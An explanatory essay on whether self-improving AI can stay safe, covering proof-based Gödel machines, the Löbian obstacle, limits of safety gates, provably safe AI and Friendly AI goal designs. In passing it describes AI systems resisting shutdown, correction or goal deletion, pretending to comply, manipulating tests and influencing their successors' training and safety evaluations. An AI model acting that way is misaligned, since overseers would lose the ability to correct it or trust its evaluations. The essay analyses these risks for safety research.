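# Designs for self-improving AI whose safety is meant to grow with its capability: claims and critiques

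## What would it mean for an AI's safety to grow with its capability?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better system, and the result then does the same. The result of each step is called a successor. It may be the old program with new code in it or a separate model that the old one helped to train. Since the early 2000s, researchers have proposed designs for AI that could go through many such steps and stay safe. Some of these researchers also want the same process to improve safety along with capability, so that nobody has to add safety afterwards. This aim is called the co-evolution of safety and capability.

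*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes the cleverest people at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later coined the term "seed AI" for a first system designed to be able to improve its own design. A seed AI only has to be good enough at AI design to produce a version that is a little better at it.

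Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed do all the work of self-improvement, whereas today's models do part of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and its *When AI builds itself* states, "We are not there yet". Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. In October 2026, a working group that included Conitzer tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, and soon found that it had to settle what the term covers, such as whether it applies when people still do some of the steps, or when they only supply hardware and approve the AI's proposals. Conitzer worries about that last arrangement, because people may go on approving steps they no longer understand because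 the AI tells them the steps are safe.

The most detailed public evidence of how far the process had gone by late 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on company data and interviews. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. The estimated pace is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the benchmark analysis, and it drops to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

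Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must either have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or "observe or expect" the rate of progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so a ninefold yearly gain in effective computing power would become 81-fold. Anthropic based the filing on an expected doubling. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had written a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic had already crossed it on the observed pace alone.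 She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

### Three things called safety

Anthropic's threshold concerns speed and does not address whether safety has kept up. The answer to that question depends on which of three properties is meant, and a system can have any one of them without the other two.

One possible meaning is goal preservation, where the system's goals stay the same when it modifies itself. Theorists like this property because they can define it exactly, by comparing the goals before and after a change. But it doesn't require the goals to be good. An AI built to raise a company's advertising revenue at any cost would satisfy it perfectly by keeping that aim through a thousand rewrites.

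People outside the field more often use "safe" to mean that a system's goals are good for people. This is harder to state and much harder to check, and preserving a system's goals does not guarantee it, even when the first system does no harm. For example, a weak AI whose only goal is to keep a company's servers running might just restart crashed programs. A far more capable successor with the same goal might find ways to stop the engineers from switching the servers off.

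Conitzer distinguishes three levels that a runaway process might reach. The AI might be a much stronger version of today's, still confined mostly to the digital world. It might run factories and robots but still reason in terms that people can follow. Or it might think in concepts that people do not have. He suggests that asking people for feedback at this third level would be like asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. If he is right, people could not judge whether the system's goals were still good for them, and it is unclear who else could. Conitzer does not know which level is likely, and doubts that anyone has thought about it enough to say.

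The remaining property is good behaviour on tests. Companies can measure this, so most published figures on "safety" are test results, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request or cheats when it has the chance. Such tests sample only some situations, and a model may act differently in others. It may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, which describes AI as a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A model with excellent goals can also fail a test because it misread the question. A rise in test scores from one generation to the next is therefore some evidence of better goals, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the tests would detect a model with bad ones.

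### The inductive safety argument

Most of the designs rest, openly or not, on an argument with the shape of a mathematical induction:

1. The first system is safe.
2. If a system is safe, the successor that it produces is safe.
3. Therefore every later system is safe, however many there are.

A research group in Shanghai has its own version, also in three steps. Such arguments are attractive because people can examine the first system while they still understand it, then use the argument to extend their verdict to systems they could never examine.

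The reasoning is valid, so the conclusion depends on the two premises. "Safe" has to mean the same thing in both. If engineers show that the first system behaves well on tests and that each step preserves goals, they have not shown that any later system will behave well or have good goals. The first system may have passed its tests with bad goals, which every successor would then inherit.

The definition of "safe" must also be strong enough for the second premise to hold. An AI could be harmless in its own conduct but a poor engineer, and so build a harmful successor by mistake. A safe system must therefore do no harm and also be able and disposed to make its successor safe. Mathematicians often meet the same problem when a claim is too weak to carry from one case to the next, and they have to prove a stronger one. Here the stronger claim makes competence part of safety, which is why people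 hope for co-evolution. A more capable system should make fewer engineering mistakes and catch more of those it makes, but its successor is also more complicated, so there are more mistakes to make.

Conitzer doubts the first premise. A popular plan in AI companies is to automate alignment research, which means having AI work out how to give AI good goals. He argues that if people start this process and then withdraw, the combined system is either aligned with humanity or not, and they will have no later chance to correct it. He allows a possible exception for a process that could simulate people faithfully and so keep consulting them, but nobody can build one at present. Building the automated researcher is then the last alignment work that people do, and he doubts they can do it well without a clear picture of what might happen. He would still prefer some automated alignment process to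 none.

The objection is strongest against designs in which people have no further role. If people check every step, they could still correct a mistake in the first system. But they can only do this if they can keep up, and Conitzer suspects that the process would be too fast and the judgements too difficult for them.

As for the second premise, designers have tried to justify it in four ways:

- **Proof.** The system may change itself only after it has proved that the change is good by a standard fixed at the start.
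- **The system's own motives.** An agent that wants something has a reason to keep wanting it, since a successor with other goals would work for other things. Likewise a corrigible system, meaning one disposed to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for it, may have reason to build a corrigible successor.
- **Help from the previous generation.** A model that people already trust trains, supervises or inspects the next, slightly stronger one.
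- **Tests.** A safety gate, which is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change, examines each successor. Its weak point is its false acceptance rate, the share of unsafe changes that it lets through.

Proofs and motives bear mainly on whether goals are preserved, and would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. Tests check behaviour. Help from the previous generation aims directly at good goals, but only as far as that generation can recognise them and wants to help. In practice companies combine these methods. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development inside the company and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. The same policy warns that models a company uses heavily may get the chance to manipulate how it trains their successors, and even the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe.

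### How small errors add up

In ordinary induction the step either holds or fails, but an engineer can usually say only that it holds with some probability. Over a long chain, small chances of failure at each step can add up to a large one.

Suppose that each step keeps the system safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that every step does so falls below one half at the 69th step, and over 100 steps it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For a 95% chance of safety over 100 steps, the failure rate per step must fall from 1% to 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%. At that lower rate, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is still about 40%. With any fixed failure rate above zero, however small, failure becomes all but certain if the chain goes on long enough.

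The picture changes if the failure rate falls as the process goes on. Let step *k* fail with probability 0.01/*k*². The first step carries a risk of 1%, the second 0.25%, and the tenth 0.01%. The chance of at least one failure cannot be greater than the sum of the separate chances, and that sum has a known limit:

0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0164

So the total risk stays below 1.7% however many steps follow. This ceiling does not require the failures to be independent.

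Here is the chance of at least one failure under four different rates, with independent steps:

| Failure rate at step *k* | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05% every time | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1% divided by *k* | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| 1% divided by *k*² | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Safety can be said to keep pace with capability if the risk per step falls fast enough for the sum of all the risks to stay small. It is not enough for every successor to be a safer builder than the last. If the risk at step *k* is 1% divided by *k*, it falls at every step, but the sum grows without limit, so failure is eventually certain, although the chance of having avoided it would stay above 50% for about 10³⁰ steps. For a real system, the sum that matters is over the steps it will actually take. That might be a handful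 if each step is a new generation of models, or many thousands if a program keeps editing its own code.

The risk could also rise with each step. If each successor is harder to check than the last, the failure rate might start at one in 10,000 and double at every step. It looks negligible for a while, but after 13 steps the chance that the system is still safe has fallen to 38%, about the same as after 100 steps at a steady 1% failure rate.

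These calculations rest on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the chance of failure at each step is independent of the other steps. If the only possible cause of failure were a single flaw in the checking procedure, present or absent from the start, then 100 steps might be hardly riskier than one. The second assumption is that a failure is permanent. Suppose instead that each step has a 1% chance of making a safe system unsafe, but that an unsafe system has a 50% chance of being repaired at each step, by people or by other AI systems. Over a long run, the system would then be safe about 98% of the time. That would not be reassuring if a single unsafe period could do irreversible harm, and a capable system with bad goals would have a reason to prevent its own repair.

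If every step came with a sound proof, and the property it proved really was safety, each term in the sum would be zero and the length of the chain would not matter.

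## Can an AI change itself only when it has proved that the change is good?

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a machine that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formula of arithmetic can refer to itself. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, but the design is precise enough to show what such a proof would guarantee and what the designers would have to get right beforehand.

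### The Gödel machine

The machine is an ordinary computer whose software has two parts. The first, an initial problem solver, deals with the outside world. It could be any standard learning program, such as one that steers a robot, and it need not be very good. The second, a proof searcher, looks for improvements to the software, including improvements to itself.

The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers write in at the start. These describe:

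- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory from one cycle to the next
- the initial software itself, which involves no circularity, since a program can contain all it needs to print its own text
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it responds to the machine's outputs
- the rewards that the machine can receive and the costs of its actions, computing time among them
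- the utility function, a formula that puts a number on the machine's prospects, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.

A rewrite then goes through these steps:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, *switchprog*, that would change some or all of the software.
2. It builds a proof about the candidate line by line. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record something it has observed in its own memory. It has no instruction for adding anything else, so no invalid step can enter the proof.
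3. It looks for one particular last line, the target theorem, where *u* is the utility function and *t* a moment in the near future:

   *u*(run *switchprog* at *t*) > *u*(leave the software alone at *t*)

4. If it finds this theorem before *t* has passed, it hands control to *switchprog*.

Most possible proofs are useless, so the order of the search matters. The searcher runs many small proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time in proportion to a probability *P*, which falls steeply as the program gets longer. If one of them would find the proof in *f* steps, the whole search takes at most a fixed multiple of *f*/*P* steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal because complexity theory ignores constant factors, but the constant factor 1/*P* may be enormous. With ten equally likely instructions, a proof-writing program 20 instructions long has a *P* of 10⁻²⁰.

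The target theorem compares switching to a rewrite now with leaving the software alone. Leaving it alone includes continuing the search, and so includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. A proof that switching now is better therefore shows that it beats waiting for any of them, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. But it is optimal only given this searcher and these axioms, and a far better program may exist that the searcher would never have found.

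Because utility covers the rest of the machine's life, the proof must also account for all the later rewrites that the change leads to. In terms of the inductive safety argument, a single proof covers the whole remaining chain. *2006* (2007), a later summary of the design, even allows for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher.

All of this holds only relative to the axioms and utility function that the designers supply, and the utility function can be anything they can write as a formula. Schmidhuber gives the example of an axiom by which total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Suppose that designers connect those bits to a button for satisfied customers to press. If the axioms imply that the machine could press the button itself, then a rewrite that makes it do so can be a provable improvement, even though it doesn't serve customers any better. The axioms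 can also be false. If they wrongly state that nobody ever walks through the warehouse where a robot works, the machine might correctly prove from them that a faster driving program is better.

The demand for proof also rules out many good changes, since the machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber's examples of easy proofs involve modest changes, such as doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, which is clearly worth the effort if the machine will run for a long time. It would be much harder to prove that a new method of learning would help in a partly unknown world. Later projects that took the Gödel machine's name dropped the requirement for proof. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, uses benchmark results to guide coding agents that edit their own code, as does the Darwin Gödel Machine.

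### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor's proofs

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. People can assume this from outside, but it becomes a problem when the machine itself has to assume it about a successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analyzed this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it produces successors that share its essential properties, as identical tiles cover a floor.

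Suppose an agent acts only when its proof system, *T*, has proved that the action is good by some fixed standard, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule. If it could foresee each of the successor's actions, it could check them one at a time, but then the successor would hardly be worth building. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov. GreaterWrong's *Vingean reflection* recounts that they ran it anyway because they understood how it searched for moves, and so had good grounds to believe that it was trying to win. This kind of reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs one cannot predict is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

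So the agent has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor will take an action only if its proof system proves that the action is good.
2. Whatever that system proves is true.
3. Therefore every action that the successor takes will be good.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The trouble lies in showing that whatever the system proves is true, and the reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for "the system *S* can prove *P*", and ⊢ for "proves". Löb's theorem is then:

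If *S* ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then *S* ⊢ *P*.

In words, a system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only if it can prove the statement itself. This is surprising because it seems harmless for a system to trust its own proofs. If *P* is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □*P* → *P* amounts to the claim that *S* is consistent, so a system that proved its own consistency would also prove that 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

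The proof needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions. If *S* proves *X*, then *S* also proves □*X*. *S* proves □*X* → □□*X*. And *S* proves □(*X* → *Y*) → (□*X* → □*Y*). It also needs a self-referential sentence *L* of the kind that Gödel invented, for which *S* proves that *L* is equivalent to □*L* → *P*. The argument then runs:

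1. By the definition of *L*, *S* proves □*L* → □(□*L* → *P*), and hence □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*).
2. *S* also proves □*L* → □□*L*, so it proves □*L* → □*P*.
3. By assumption, *S* proves □*P* → *P*. So it proves □*L* → *P*.
4. But □*L* → *P* is equivalent to *L*. So *S* proves *L*, and therefore □*L*.
5. From □*L* and □*L* → *P*, *S* proves *P*.

Suppose the successor uses the same proof system as the agent, and let *P* be "action *b* is good". For the agent to approve the successor by the general argument, *T* must prove □*P* → *P* for every action *b* that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that every such action is good, including the worst.

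Fallenstein and Soares (2014) developed a full model of this in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests other actions. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the action does at least as well as the fallback. If the proof system included the assumption that whatever it proves is true, the agent could prove that every action meets this standard, which would make the fallback the worst choice available. With ordinary set theory, which lacks that assumption, the agent cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite that leaves most of its design alone, an inability called the Löbian obstacle.

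The agent can still trust a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own. Let *T*₀ be ordinary set theory, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with added axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true. *T*₂ adds the same axioms about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*₇ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₆, which can approve one in *T*₅. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in *T*₀ and cannot use the same argument again. The levels could run out fast, because the model treats leaving the code alone as a rewrite into an identical agent, so each new decision uses up a level. A designer could start a trillion levels up, and a real process might then never reach *T*₀. But each generation would still be able to prove less than the one before it, even though it is meant to be more capable.

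The Gödel machine meets the same obstacle, as Fallenstein and Soares point out. If it rejects a rewrite, it remains a Gödel machine, so it has to compare the rewrite with the results of its own future reasoning. It cannot prove that its proof system is consistent, so for all it can prove, its future self might accept a rewrite because of a contradiction, and that rewrite might by luck be the best one possible. It therefore cannot prove that any given rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. Some of Schmidhuber's easy cases escape this problem, but few real improvements are as clear-cut. In one, the rewrite would have the machine press a lever that earns the maximum reward at every step, whereas its present program would first go through an unrewarded set-up phase. Nothing the old program might prove later could beat the maximum, so the consistency of its proof system does not matter.

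### Ways round the obstacle, and what they cost

Giving the agent trust in its own future reasoning by some other route can make it put off acting forever, even though a reasonable person does have such trust. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants somebody to press a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will be in exactly the same situation a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that pressing can wait because the button will get pressed anyway. Either way somebody presses the button, so the agent sees no need to do it now. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.

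This is the procrastination paradox, which arises from the agent's trust in its successor's reasoning and does not depend on the details of formal logic. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore also protects against the paradox, and a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

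The most promising result within logic is Fallenstein's 2013 discovery of an endless sequence of sound proof systems in which each can trust the next. An agent could therefore keep rewriting itself forever, although each system is still weaker than the one before. The trust extends only to statements of the form "at every time, such-and-such holds", where a computer could check the claim for any given time. "Up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world" is such a claim, but "somebody will eventually press a button" is not. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of total future rewards can also take the required form, as long as later rewards count for less and a computer can calculate all the quantities. Many safety requirements are about things that must never happen, so the restriction may matter little for safety.

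Other researchers stopped requiring certainty. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues devised a logic in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about itself, but a year later Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox arises there in nearly the same form. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from agents that maximise expected utility, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not choose to modify that self given the chance. They show that an agent which settles its entire policy in one calculation has no reason to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. But such an agent has already worked out all its future decisions, so it does not need to trust a later self to make them, and no powerful agent could feasibly plan this way.

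For an agent that decides case by case, Demski and colleagues first had to assume that its decisions never work against each other. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then look for more modest ones. They also say that such theorems are a long way from yielding practical advice. An agent that sees no reason to modify itself preserves its properties but doesn't improve, so a theorem that supports recursive self-improvement would have to cover an agent that approves a successor smarter than itself.

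Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent if they allow self-referential sentences. It offers two new logics that avoid this inconsistency. By the proof above, any logic that keeps both self-reference and general self-trust must drop at least one of the Löb conditions or some more basic rule of logic.

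Another option is to require only approximate trust in a successor, over a limited period, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) does. For a chain of successors, this leaves open what happens after the period ends, and small doubts at each step could add up. It is also unclear how much the obstacle would affect an agent that can only search for short proofs. Given a proof of □*P* → *P*, Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of *P* exists, but not that it is short. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the second proof might be than the first. If it is astronomically longer, such an agent might never find the disastrous proof.

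### What an outside check can decide

So far the agent has had to judge its own kind of reasoning. A separate program could instead act as a safety gate. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether an automatic gate could get every case right. They call a gate sound if it accepts only genuine improvements, which gives it a false acceptance rate of zero, and complete if it accepts all genuine improvements. The gate may read the code of both the old and new programs, and it must always reach a verdict.

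They proved that no gate can be both sound and complete, even for a very simple standard of quality. Let a program score 1 if it stops and prints 1 when it receives the input 0, and let it score 0 otherwise. Suppose the old program scores 0. Against any gate, someone can write a new program that runs the gate on itself, waits for the verdict and then makes that verdict wrong:

- If the gate accepts the new program, the program prints 0. The gate has accepted a change that is no improvement.
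- If the gate rejects it, the program prints 1. The gate has turned away an improvement.

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and takes at least two values that can be ranked, so it applies to safety as well. It is close to Rice's theorem (1953), by which no procedure can decide for all programs whether their behaviour has a given property, unless every program has it or none does. Moser and colleagues extend the impossibility to a gate that only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals, and to one that makes random choices with a limited error rate. Keeping the gate secret might prevent an opponent from writing the program that defeats it, but that program still exists. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults people.

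Soundness is easy to get without completeness, since a gate that rejects every change is sound. A more useful gate, like the Gödel machine's, accepts a change only when it comes with a valid proof that the change is good. If the proof system is sound, this gate never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that it rejects infinitely many good ones. If safety comes first, rejecting good changes is better than accepting bad ones, though it limits capability.

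A gate can be both sound and complete if its designers limit what it has to evaluate. If it receives a fixed number of proposals and checks only what each program does within a fixed number of steps, it can run every proposal to find out. The program that defeats the unlimited gate now fails, because running the gate takes longer than the time limit. But an improvement now means an improvement within that limit, which can be badly misleading over many rounds. For example, a program might be able to solve ten tasks, but all too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update speeds up one slow task enough to count and makes the program fail at another. The gate is correct by its own measure to accept each update, because the score rises every time. After five updates the score is 5, but the program can solve only five tasks instead of ten. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally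 repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would expose the loss.

Designers can avoid having to judge every possible program, though, by accepting only successors whose form makes them easy to verify. A bridge engineer likewise doesn't need a method for deciding whether every possible steel structure will stand. Schmidhuber gave a similar answer to Rice's theorem. He wrote that it concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

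*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) gives a small working example. Its core is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and those programs can change its rules. Each change must come with a proof that it extends the old rules without altering what they already did, and a small trusted checker verifies the proof. One accepted change lets a number stand for multiplication by that number, so that (2 3 4) yields 24, while (+ 1 2) still yields 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A language model could propose changes and write the proofs without anyone having to trust it.

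Because the trusted checker stays the same, no proof has to establish that a future checker is reliable, and the Löbian obstacle does not arise. But the proofs guarantee only a modest property, and an interpreter is far simpler than a large neural network. The reply that designers need only verifiable successors works if very capable AI can take a verifiable form, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

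### Proofs about the physical world

An interpreter is a mathematical object, whereas the safety of an AI depends on what it does to people. In a 2013 paper, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building powerful and safe AI in stages. Developers would first build systems of limited power and use formal methods to prove that these systems stay within safe bounds. The systems would then help design and verify somewhat stronger ones, with high confidence in safety at every stage. This plan follows the inductive safety argument, with verification at each step.

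Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extended the idea to any program written by an AI that nobody trusts. The AI could write the program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and simple hardware could check the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy and mechanical, and however clever the AI is, it cannot produce a valid proof of something false. They want the chips that run AI, and also drones and DNA synthesis machines, to carry out only instructions that come with a proof of safety. The chips would then not run a successor AI until its proof had passed the check.

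People would still write the specification, with help from AI. Most of the resulting programs would not be neural networks, whose inner workings Tegmark and Omohundro consider "far too messy" to verify easily. They hope that AI can extract what the networks have learned and turn it into ordinary code. People have produced a complete operating system kernel, seL4, with proofs of its properties, but it took what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". AI would have to do such work quickly and on a large scale. By 2026, Amin was describing machine-written changes that come with their own proofs as "becoming practical".

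A year later Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the approach a general form. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI has three components:

- **A world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain about it.
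- **A safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier**, which provides a proof, or at least an upper limit on the probability of harm, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

They argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They compare this with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

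Critics object that harm and the world are hard to describe formally. A proof that an AI will never harm a person requires formal definitions of harm and of causing it, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither is easy to give. The proof also depends on a model of the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that a proof based on current physics may lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". He also doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a real general AI will stay near its initial goal, unless the design needs an impossible amount of computing power.

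A safety proof is probably weaker where it has to anticipate an attacker or model the human body than in its physics. A designer might prove that a lock opens only to the right key, but the proof would not cover a burglar who takes the door off its hinges or talks the owner into lending the key. The DNA synthesis machine is a harder case. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of the human body that predicts the sequence's effects, and no such model exists. The machine could provably refuse every sequence on a list of known dangers, but a capable adversary would design one that is not on the list.

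Proponents reply that the description does not have to be perfect. Designers can define harm separately for a particular setting, or require an AI to satisfy several specifications at once. The world model can err on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than could occur, and the verifier can give a probability instead of a certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues add that tests also rely on assumptions, above all that the conditions of use will resemble those of the test. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with problems that are easy to specify, such as ensuring that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

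This reply is convincing for things that engineers have designed, such as software and network protocols. A proof that an AI cannot access the code of its own safety gate would be valuable in any self-improvement process, even if nobody could define harm. The reply is much weaker for an AI that acts freely among people. If the model allows for everything that might go wrong, hardly any action will pass, and a limit on the probability of harm is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. If there is a 5% chance that the model omits something essential, a calculated risk of one in a million is not very reassuring.

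An omission from the world model could also become more dangerous with each successor, even if every proof is valid. It may do no harm while the systems are too weak to exploit it. A more capable successor considers more ways of meeting the specification, so it is more likely to find one that counts as safe only because the model leaves something out. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which it acts, partly because powerful AI will create new situations. The world model would then have to improve along with the AI. An AI could help write the new model, but somebody would still have to judge whether it describes the real world, because that cannot be proved.

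## Can a first AI be given goals that survive its own growth?

Since a proof cannot correct a bad specification, some designers have tried to make self-improving AI safe through the goals of the first system. If those goals are right, greater intelligence should make the system better at passing them on to its successors. Ideally, it would also notice and correct any goals its makers had stated badly. But an AI that holds its goals firmly enough to keep them through thousands of rewrites may not let anyone correct them.

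### Why an agent would protect its goals

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used a toy case to explain the problem. An AI has three ultimate goals, and its programmers want to delete one. If the AI stops them, its future self will work for all three goals instead of only two. The AI judges both futures by its current goals, so it stops the programmers. By the same reasoning, it would refuse to rewrite itself in any way that dropped a goal.

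In 2008 Omohundro included goal protection among the "basic AI drives", tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced goal-directed system unless its designers took precautions. Other drives include self-preservation, resource acquisition and self-improvement.

The argument is that an agent would try to keep its goals, but it could try and fail. There are also exceptions, such as Yudkowsky's example of an AI whose goal is growth and whose makers will destroy it unless it changes that goal. Giving in might serve the old goal better than being destroyed, though pretending to give in would serve it better still. The argument also assumes an agent that already judges every future by one fixed standard. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader, Roko, grants that such an agent would not knowingly change its standard, but sees no evidence that self-modification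 turns other kinds of mind into such agents. People, for example, often don't mind when their aims change with experience.

An agent that protects its goals will also protect any mistakes its designers made in them, and will get better at this as it becomes more capable.

### Goals that the AI treats as guesses

Yudkowsky wanted what he called Friendly AI, an AI that would benefit people and not harm them however capable it became. He ruled out safeguards that relied on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed, because such safeguards would fail as the AI improved.

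Yudkowsky showed what can go wrong in a series of short dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mummy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he protests, an AI with fixed goals replies that changing its goals would mean fewer copies. In the next version, the AI's highest goal is that the programmer should be satisfied with its goals, so it proposes to rewire his brain. In the version Yudkowsky wanted, the AI remembers that it has been wrong about its goals before. It judges that a ten-second delay does little harm compared with a disaster, and asks the programmer what he meant.

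To get this behaviour, the AI has to treat its stated goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, much as a belief about the sky concerns the real sky. Yudkowsky called this external reference semantics. What the programmers say is then evidence, which the AI can weigh by the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose it is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. It also thinks that the programmers usually comment, are almost always right, and are more likely to speak up about something bad. Yudkowsky spreads these beliefs over 100,000 possible worlds:

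| | They call it Friendly | They call it unfriendly | They say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| The action is unfriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

The AI starts out 90% confident that the action is Friendly. If the programmers call it unfriendly, they are right in 9,000 of the 9,009 worlds the AI could then be in, so its confidence drops to 0.1%. If they approve, its confidence rises to 99.86%. If they say nothing, the AI treats this as weak approval, and its confidence rises from 90% to about 95%.

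Uncertainty about its goals also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct. The plan then has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually affects all the options equally, so it does not change the choice. It matters if one option would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI would then lose the chance to correct the description. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI has a 90% chance of choosing the right goal if it asks and a 50% chance if it does not.

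The AI also has no reason to cheat by editing its goals if the "Friendliness" entry in its memory only describes something outside the AI, because editing the description would not change what it describes. If the AI were instead trying to achieve whatever the entry contained, it could replace the entry with something easy.

The programmers might also have made a mistake in how the AI handles goals, rather than in the goals themselves. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to see itself as the result of a chain of causes that began with its programmers' intentions, and to undo whatever had interfered with those intentions along the way. Someone who means to type "friendly" but accidentally types "frqendly" would correct the *q*. Likewise, the AI should have no reason to keep a bug or a flipped bit in memory just because it has become part of the AI. If the programmers came to regret the whole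 design, the AI should rewrite itself as they ought to have written it. A 2002 mailing-list post, *Re: QUES: CFAI*, summarizes this as "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built."

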